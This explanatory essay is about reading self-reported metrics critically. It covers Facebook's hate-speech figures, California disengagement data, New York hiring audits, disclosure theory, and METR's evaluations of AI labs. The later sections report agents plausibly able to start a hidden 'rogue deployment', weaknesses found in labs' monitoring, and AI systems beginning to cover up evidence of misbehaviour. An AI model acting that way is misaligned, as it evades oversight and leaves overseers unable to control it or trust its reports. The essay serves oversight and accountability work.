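5. Look for a result that could have come out badly. A planted-error test can embarrass the company that runs it. A statement that all clerks have completed oversight training almost never can.
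6. Look for uncertainty. If the summary gives counts but no interval, the reader can calculate one. For 84 of 100, the 95% interval is about 76% to 90%.

The check on the denominator comes first because the others are of little use to a reader who doesn't know what a percentage measures. The fifth check is the easiest to pass without being candid, since a company can include one harmless unfavorable figure. None of the six checks would detect invented counts.

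Older self-reporting schemes show what can go wrong when readers can't make these checks or don't think to. Facebook's figures on hate speech used a misleading denominator, California's self-driving reports used a definition that made companies hard to compare, and most of New York's audits of hiring tools were missing.

### Facebook's two denominators

Facebook began reporting a "proactive rate" for hate speech with data from the last quarter of 2017. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) defines it as the share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before a user reported it. The rate started at 23.6% and reached 51.9% in July to September 2018, according to Facebook's timeline *Hate Speech* (2020). By early 2021 it was about 97%.

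The proactive rate's denominator is the hate speech Facebook removed, so a post that stays up can't lower the rate. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts. Software finds 39, a user reports one more, and Facebook removes all 40. The proactive rate is 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, but Facebook has removed only 4% of the hateful posts.

Journalists confused the share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before users reported it with the share of all hate speech that it removed. The Drum (2021), a marketing trade publication, reported in May that Facebook now removed 97% of all hate speech before anyone saw it. This used the wrong denominator and also got the timing wrong, since people may see a post many times before anyone reports it. Fox Business similarly reported, in *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%*, that AI removed more than 97% of content deemed hateful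 or dangerous.

In October 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on leaked internal Facebook documents. *How Facebook Hides How Terrible It Is With Hate Speech*, a blog post that quotes press coverage of the leak, puts the company's internal estimate of the share of hate speech it removed at 3% to 5%. Citi Newsroom reports another alleged internal finding, that automated systems removed only 1% of posts that broke Facebook's rules. That figure covers the rules in general, not hate speech specifically.

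Facebook (2021) denied misrepresenting its progress. It argued that people should judge it by prevalence, the share of content views that are of hate speech.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of | Value around early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | removed hate speech that Facebook found before a user reported it | hate speech that Facebook removed | about 97% |
| Removal rate | hate speech that Facebook removed | all hate speech on the platform | 3% to 5%, in press accounts of the leak |
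| Prevalence | views of hate speech | all views of content | 0.05% to 0.06% |

All three figures could be accurate. Prevalence had roughly halved since the third quarter of 2020, and Facebook explained that its tools also limit how widely a suspect post spreads, which reduces views without removing anything. For an ordinary user, prevalence is the best of the three measures. It is less useful to someone attacked by name in a hateful post, because a post with only 20 views hardly changes prevalence. Even at a prevalence of 0.05%, every billion views include 500,000 views of hate speech.

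The proactive rate also rises if users report fewer posts. Of every 1,000 hateful posts that Facebook removed in late 2017, users had reported about 764 before its software found them. If users had reported half as many and the software had still found only the other 236, the rate would have risen from 24% to 38%, while the number of removed posts would have fallen from 1,000 to 618.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still included a proactive rate in 2026, alongside prevalence, the amount of content acted on, and appeals. The hate speech category is now called "hateful conduct", so anyone extending the series from 2017 should first check whether the policy still covers the same posts. An AI developer could easily publish a similar number by reporting what share of its known incidents its own monitors found first.

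### California's disengagement reports

Under rules that California replaced in April 2026, companies testing self-driving cars had to report "disengagements" to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, describes a disengagement as any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. A driver who grabbed the wheel to avoid a cyclist and one who took over early because of roadworks would each have added one to the count.

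Disengagements per mile, like an override rate, depend on the human as well as the machine. Suppose two companies use identical software and each drives 100,000 miles. The first tells its test drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, and they do so 100 times. The second tells them to wait until a crash seems likely, and they do so ten times. The second company would rank far ahead on disengagements per mile, although its testing is more dangerous. Differences in roads would distort the comparison further, since drivers have fewer reasons to take over on an empty motorway than in a city centre.

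The DMV concluded that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because of a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The DMV wanted data on performance problems rather than on "operational decisions or conservative safety practices".

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that companies must report hard braking, miles travelled and immobilisations (when a driverless car gets stuck and needs a person to move it), and must give more information about collisions. A background paper for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), calls the changes the most significant since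 2018, when the state first allowed driverless testing. Some of the changes are still being phased in.

The new count should be more informative because it no longer penalises a company for having cautious drivers. But someone now has to judge why the driver took over, and that will usually be the company first. It can label a doubtful case "precautionary" and leave it out of the count. Hard braking and mileage leave less room for interpretation because the car's instruments can record them.

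Commenters on the draft rules had asked for the narrower measure, partly so that companies wouldn't have to report routine events. Their interest in the change doesn't make it wrong, but the reported numbers will probably fall even if the cars drive exactly as before. A newspaper that compared a company's last disengagement count with its first count of system failures could therefore wrongly report an improvement.

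### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools each year for bias by race and gender. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. A later search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 audit reports by early November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500.

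The searches can't establish that nearly every employer was breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on what their recruiters do with the score, which an outsider can't see.

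*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply. It might be waiting for an auditor, have put the report where applicants won't find it, or send its notices by email. Or it might have had the audit done and kept the results to itself. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) adds that some employers had moved away from the tools because of the law, so some published nothing because the law had changed their behaviour.

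Auditors report an impact ratio, which divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that employers published were below 0.8. But people in the auditing industry said in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

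Employers had a financial reason to withhold bad results. The maximum fine for one continuing violation was about $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination case that cost far more. The published audits therefore probably overrepresent good results, although the study couldn't prove this.

Even the published reports omitted 20% of the ratios, as the city's rules allow for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Ratios for small groups are unreliable, but omitting them meant that applicants from indigenous groups, in particular, often learned nothing about how the tool treated them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that employers could also leave some historical data, such as particular time periods, out of an audit if they disclosed the choice.

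In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The city had particular trouble spotting breaches when an employer disclosed neither its use of AI nor an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

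*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, gives figures from the review. Among 32 companies, the city had found one problem and the state's auditors found at least 17. The city had received only two complaints in two years, but this wasn't good evidence that employers were complying, since applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists. One company can have several problems and the 32 may not be typical, so the auditors' count doesn't show that half of New York's employers break the law.

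### Should silence count as bad news?

Economists have a well-known argument for assuming the worst about a company that stays silent. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a closed box that buyers know holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but doesn't have to reveal it. A seller with three apples would get a better price by stating "at least three" than by staying silent, so buyers can conclude that a silent seller has none. By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore gains nothing by withholding the exact number.

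In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result with what he called a persuasion game. A salesman can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them, and the buyer decides how much to buy. If the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything that matters.

With several sellers, disclosure spreads from the best to the worst, which economists call unravelling. For example, suppose three companies have reviewers who catch 90%, 60% and 30% of errors. If none of them publishes its rate, a buyer who knows these rates but not which company has which expects 60% from each. The best company therefore publishes its 90%. The buyer now expects an average of 45% from the other two, so the middle company publishes its 60%. The buyer can then work out that the last company's rate is 30%.

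*Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the research, lists eight assumptions behind this result, and several of them don't hold for AI agents. If they all did, regulators wouldn't need to require disclosure.

One assumption is that sellers know their own quality. A company that has never planted errors to test its reviewers doesn't know how many they catch. *Certification Design with Common Values* cites a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye that if some sellers don't know their quality, those with bad results can stay silent and pass for sellers who never measured. If nine out of ten silent companies have never run a test, silence is weak evidence of a bad result. A duty to publish every result could make this worse, because a company can avoid a bad result by not running the test. The review gives the example of a drug company that studies side effects less because it would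 have to disclose whatever it found.

Buyers must also be able to verify what the seller discloses. In Grossman's example, anyone can open the box and count the apples, but a customer can't count the errors that a company's reviewers missed. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can also detect when the salesman is withholding something, which a reader of a system card usually can't do.

Disclosure must also carry no expense or risk for the company. Running a planted-error test costs money, and publishing the result can create legal risk, as it did for New York's employers. A company with a good result this year may stay silent because it fears that readers will expect the figure again next year, when it might be worse.

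Finally, readers have to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold information and another had to guess it. The players with the information revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. But many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Someone buying an agent rarely gets such feedback, because they seldom learn what a silent company knew.

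Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, which is closer to the position of someone reading a one-page summary. The salesman reports the most favourable facts, and a sensible buyer assumes that every fact left out is no better than the worst one reported. Suppose the invented retailer tests its clerks on ten kinds of planted error but publishes only the three best detection rates: 90%, 85% and 80%. A reader who follows Milgrom's rule should assume the other seven are 80% or lower. The rule works only for figures of the same kind, so a reader can't use it to infer a detection rate from, say, a response time.

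Silence is therefore weak evidence of a bad result unless there is reason to think the company has the figure. If the invented retailer published a detection rate in September and dropped it from the next report, readers should ask why, and they should be more suspicious if the retailer mentions that it ran the test again. A retailer that has never published the rate may never have measured it, which is also a concern but does not necessarily point to a bad result.

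### When a figure becomes a target

A figure that was informative when a company began to collect it can become useless once decisions depend on it. *Null Compliance* cites Donald Campbell and Charles Goodhart, who observed that measurements become less reliable as people rely on them more to make decisions. The effect is strongest near a threshold such as the 0.8 impact ratio, because a small adjustment there can change the outcome.

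In one well-studied example, some US states published report cards on how well patients did at each hospital, partly to encourage better care. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* describes evidence that the report cards led providers to avoid the sickest patients, which improved the scores without improving treatment.

A required minimum could distort override rates in the same way. Suppose a regulator worries that clerks at the invented retailer approve refunds without reading them, and requires them to override at least 5%. They currently override 40 of 2,000 large refunds, so they need another 60. Catching the 24 wrong refunds they still miss would take much more careful work and wouldn't be enough to meet the requirement. Changing 60 correct refunds from 300 euros to 299 would be far easier. The override rate would then reach 5%, but the same 24 wrong refunds would still go out and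 60 customers would each lose a euro.

A reader could detect this from a second figure, the share of overrides that a second reviewer agrees with. That share was 36 of 40, or 90%, before the target, and would be 36 of 100 afterwards. When a company reports that it has met a target, readers should look for the figure that would get worse if staff had met it in the easiest way. They should also ask whether anyone's bonus, contract or permission to operate depends on the target.

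### The case for self-reporting

The best argument for self-reported figures is that only the operator has the data. Even Facebook's critics relied on estimates by Facebook's own employees. An outside researcher can test a public chatbot, but can't count how often a retailer's clerks reverse its agent's decisions or how many actions a laboratory's monitor blocks. Readers who dismissed every self-reported figure would usually have no other figures to use.

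Flawed figures can also show a trend. Facebook's proactive rate was a poor guide to how much hate speech it removed, but its rise from 23.6% to about 97% is reasonable evidence that software had taken over most of the detection from users. A steady bias affects the level of a series more than its direction. This argument fails if the bias changes, for example because users report less.

Publishing results also makes them harder to withdraw. One New York employer took down an audit that showed impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, but others had already archived it. The employer may have had a good reason, such as no longer using the tool, but because it had published the audit, people could notice the removal and ask why. Facebook likewise made it harder to stop reporting prevalence if the number got worse, because it had invited people to judge it on that measure.

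These are good reasons to publish imperfect figures, but they don't justify publishing a percentage without its counts and definition. Facebook could have kept its proactive rate and printed "of the hate speech we removed" beside the number every time. The same reasons don't require a company to keep using a bad measure. When the invented retailer replaces a measure, it should publish both the old and the new one for at least one quarter, so readers can see how much of the change comes from the new definition.

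## Having the figures checked by outsiders

Outside checkers can find faults that readers of a published summary cannot, and they can find more when they have more access. Someone who reads only a company's finished report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it gives. With the underlying data, a checker can also find arithmetic mistakes, and with the raw logs, they can find cases that the company graded wrongly. Tests can reveal failures that never appeared in a log. Evaluators who work inside the company can find out which data, logs and tests exist.

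It also matters who picks the material, who pays, and who can remove passages before publication. METR, the non-profit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways, has done most of these kinds of check:

| Form of checking | Example | Who picks the material | Who pays | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a finished report | METR on misalignment risk at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic, by writing the report | METR's donors | Anthropic, which could also block publication |
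| Recalculation from supplied data | METR on Anthropic's rate of progress, November 2026 | METR asks, Anthropic decides what to supply | METR's donors; Anthropic gives free use of its models | Anthropic, for anything non-public |
| Sampling of raw logs | an auditor at the invented retailer | the auditor | the retailer | the retailer, within limits set by the contract |
| Independent testing | METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | the evaluators, within the access OpenAI gives | METR's donors, for METR's part | OpenAI |
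| Evaluators inside the company | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies laptops and office space | Anthropic, for a few kinds of information |

METR takes no payment for its assessments, and its *Updates* page reports that donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for access. Its *Featured Research* page marks nearly all its assessments of companies and models as partnerships. The exceptions are its tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and test without permission.

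### Reviewing a finished report

Anthropic argues in its published risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August 2026 report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The veto still matters, because readers can't tell whether a company has blocked other reviews.

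Outside reviewers may agree with a company's conclusion but find its evidence inadequate. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully.

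METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. An announcement that "METR agrees with our risk assessment" would have been true, but it would have left out the more useful finding, that Anthropic's evidence was probably not enough on its own.

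If an outside reviewer publishes only a review of a company's corrected report, readers never learn how reliable the first version was. METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. It recommends the original review, which describes the report as METR first received it. The second covers the changes expected in Anthropic's planned revision.

A report with no redactions can still be impossible to check. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and the staff survey. To assess it, METR needed a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared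 both redacted and unredacted drafts, which allows a reviewer to judge whether the redacted passages would change a reader's mind.

### Recalculating figures and sampling logs

Suppose an outside auditor asks the invented retailer for the grades behind its claim that the agent handled 85% of closed cases correctly. The retailer's spreadsheet lists 1,000 cases, with 850 marked correct, so the arithmetic is right. But the auditor still doesn't know whether the grades are.

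The auditor next picks 200 of the 1,000 cases at random, opens the original conversations and payment records, and grades the cases without seeing the retailer's marks. The auditor finds 156 correct, or 78%, with a 95% interval of about 72% to 84%. The retailer's graders were probably too generous. If 78% is right, the agent closed and correctly handled about 62% of all cases (80% × 78%), not 68%.

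The auditor has to choose the 200 cases, because the retailer could pick easy ones, and the result would then apply only to those. The list of 1,000 may also be incomplete. To check this, the auditor can compare the agent's log of refunds with the bank's records, which the retailer doesn't control. If the bank's records show 10,400 refunds and the log shows 10,000, the auditor needs to find the missing 400 before calculating anything else.

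METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so it went further than reading OpenAI's account. METR described its methods in an appendix but didn't publish its prompts or code, so another team could follow the approach but not repeat it exactly.

### Testing by outsiders

The invented retailer chose the planted errors for its own test, including the mix of easy and hard ones. An outside tester could instead base the mix on errors found in the auditor's sample and keep the test dates secret. The retailer would then have much less room to improve its score without improving its reviews.

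METR tested several companies' agents in a pilot exercise between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally.
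2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on all four and sent them a draft a week before publication. They could comment, but they had no right to approve it.

METR asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

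Any company could leave the pilot without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

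METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies influenced these choices. This admission makes the report more credible, but a regulator comparing the four companies would still lack much of the information it needs. METR wants clearer standards for what companies disclose in future assessments.

Outsiders can test the monitoring as well as the agents. METR tested some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for three weeks in early 2026, and METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. Both tests found new weaknesses. OpenAI has told the evaluators that it fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't verified this.

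The terms at OpenAI were fairly restrictive. CNA reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Readers of the summary would therefore be unable to tell whether OpenAI had made major cuts or none.

In October 2026, METR proposed surveying known misbehaviour by AI systems and then testing whether that record understates the risk. The survey alone, like any incident count, can include only what somebody noticed. METR warned in the same month that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If they get better at it, fewer incidents could be recorded even as the risk increases.

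### Working inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its findings without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

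This arrangement is the highest of three levels. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, explains that evaluators at the lowest level do narrow checks and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and don't need permission. METR, so far the only evaluator at the highest level, can also publicly describe the nature of any redaction and comment on whether it was justified.

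The main advantage is that METR doesn't have to know what to ask for. An outside reviewer can request a test's results only if they know the test exists, but someone inside may hear about it from a colleague. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners and have decades of examined practice, while six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with what Anthropic produces. That is a good reason to be wary of a general statement that METR "found no problems", but it is less of an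 objection to a specific finding, since six people can establish that one figure is wrong. METR could reduce the problem by listing the areas it didn't examine.

There is also an important difference between this arrangement and banking supervision. Banks can't send their examiners away, but Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary.

### Has AI doubled Anthropic's rate of progress?

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI had sped up its research by a factor of 1.5 or more, according to the newsletter thezvi. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The two estimates mostly agree, despite the different numbers.

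Anthropic's estimate concerns AI's effect on research. METR mainly measured the rate at which Anthropic's models improved, whatever the cause. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and compared growth in two periods:

acceleration = yearly growth in the score since October 2025 ÷ yearly growth before October 2025

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had earlier made in two. METR's overall judgement, based also on interviews and internal data, was "around twice" the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

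Part of the acceleration had other causes. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, with substantial uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) wasn't responsible. If 80% of the extra progress came from AI, the effect of AI alone would be about 1.7 times:

1 + 0.80 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Using the ends of METR's interval instead of 1.9 gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4. Anthropic's "at least 1.5" is consistent with most of that range, so the two don't clearly conflict. But if the true figure is between 1.4 and 1.5, Anthropic's minimum was slightly too high.

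This conversion is rough because the starting points may differ. METR compares Anthropic with its own past, when its researchers already had some help from AI. Anthropic's August risk report compared its research with how fast it would go without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains. If AI already made research 10% faster in the earlier period, its total effect would be a speedup of about 1.9 times (1.1 × 1.72), even though the index would show the same growth.

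Anthropic reported its own estimate from the index, 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher figure because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. An outsider using only public models would therefore miss part of the acceleration. METR's estimate also depends on scores the public can't check.

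METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it could exaggerate real improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

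Staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls in October, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

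#### What the public could see in August

The clearer disagreement concerns Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a speedup above two overall seemed plausible.

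METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

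"Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible description of Anthropic's central estimate, but most readers would probably have imagined a figure well below two and would not have known how unsure Anthropic was. Nobody reading only the public version could have discovered this discrepancy.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which matters for deciding whether Anthropic should already have taken extra precautions.

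METR's own conclusions are also hard to check. It submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing. But researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence, and other experts might have read it differently.

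### Evidence before verification

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying AI companies' claims about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She says that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, that the companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. Checking the existing claims would therefore achieve little. She argues that people first need far more concrete evidence, both from the companies and from outside investigators who test hypotheses as scientists do.

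Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Competitors could then learn safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is difficult to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists who don't profit from faster AI development could join the discussion about standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less by choosing a friendly one. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but wouldn't have to accept the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions.

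The argument is strong for claims like "AI makes our research significantly faster", but it applies less well to simple counts. The invented retailer's claim that clerks caught 60 of 100 planted errors is precise enough to verify now, and an auditor could do so without publishing any customer's record. METR, Cotra's employer, would probably also gain from more outside investigations, although she writes in a personal capacity and her proposal would make METR's own mistakes easier to find.

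Six weeks later, METR's report on Anthropic fell well short of her standard, and METR acknowledged that it had not achieved transparency about its evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about.

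The roadmap argument is reasonable for technical methods but weaker for results, since readers can't learn how to speed up research from a number showing that it has sped up. The public can't judge whether Anthropic mostly removed methods or results. A second evaluator or a government body could read the full report and state publicly whether it agrees with METR. Outside scientists still wouldn't have the evidence, but the conclusion would depend less on one organisation's judgement. Companies could also publish more themselves. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

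Security is a more practical objection. AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors, and every organisation that holds confidential data is another target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

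These incidents are a good reason to keep raw data on the company's premises, as OpenAI did by giving evaluators devices that never left the building. The risk of theft doesn't justify keeping the findings secret, though, since anyone can read them once they are published.

The amount of work depends on what is being checked. The assessment of Anthropic took METR roughly 28 person-weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Doing this every quarter at four companies would take nine or ten full-time people, plus a good deal of the companies' own staff time. A donor-funded non-profit could fund that, though it may struggle to find enough qualified people. At the invented retailer, regrading 200 cases at five minutes each would take about 17 hours.

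### Promises and legal duties

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories. Anthropic started its arrangement with METR a month later. OpenAI has promised to do the same. Its summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research doesn't fulfil that promise, because the pilot came earlier and had much tighter limits on publication. The promise will mean more once OpenAI names an evaluator and publishes its redaction terms.

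On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that includes independent evaluation. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A signatory could therefore hire an auditor only to read a finished report and still claim to have complied.

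Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory from 2028 for the most advanced AI developers, though the requirement wouldn't reach a business like the invented retailer. Until then, most outside checks on developers will remain largely voluntary. New York City's hiring law also requires independent audits but has led to few published reports, which suggests that a legal duty alone may not be enough.
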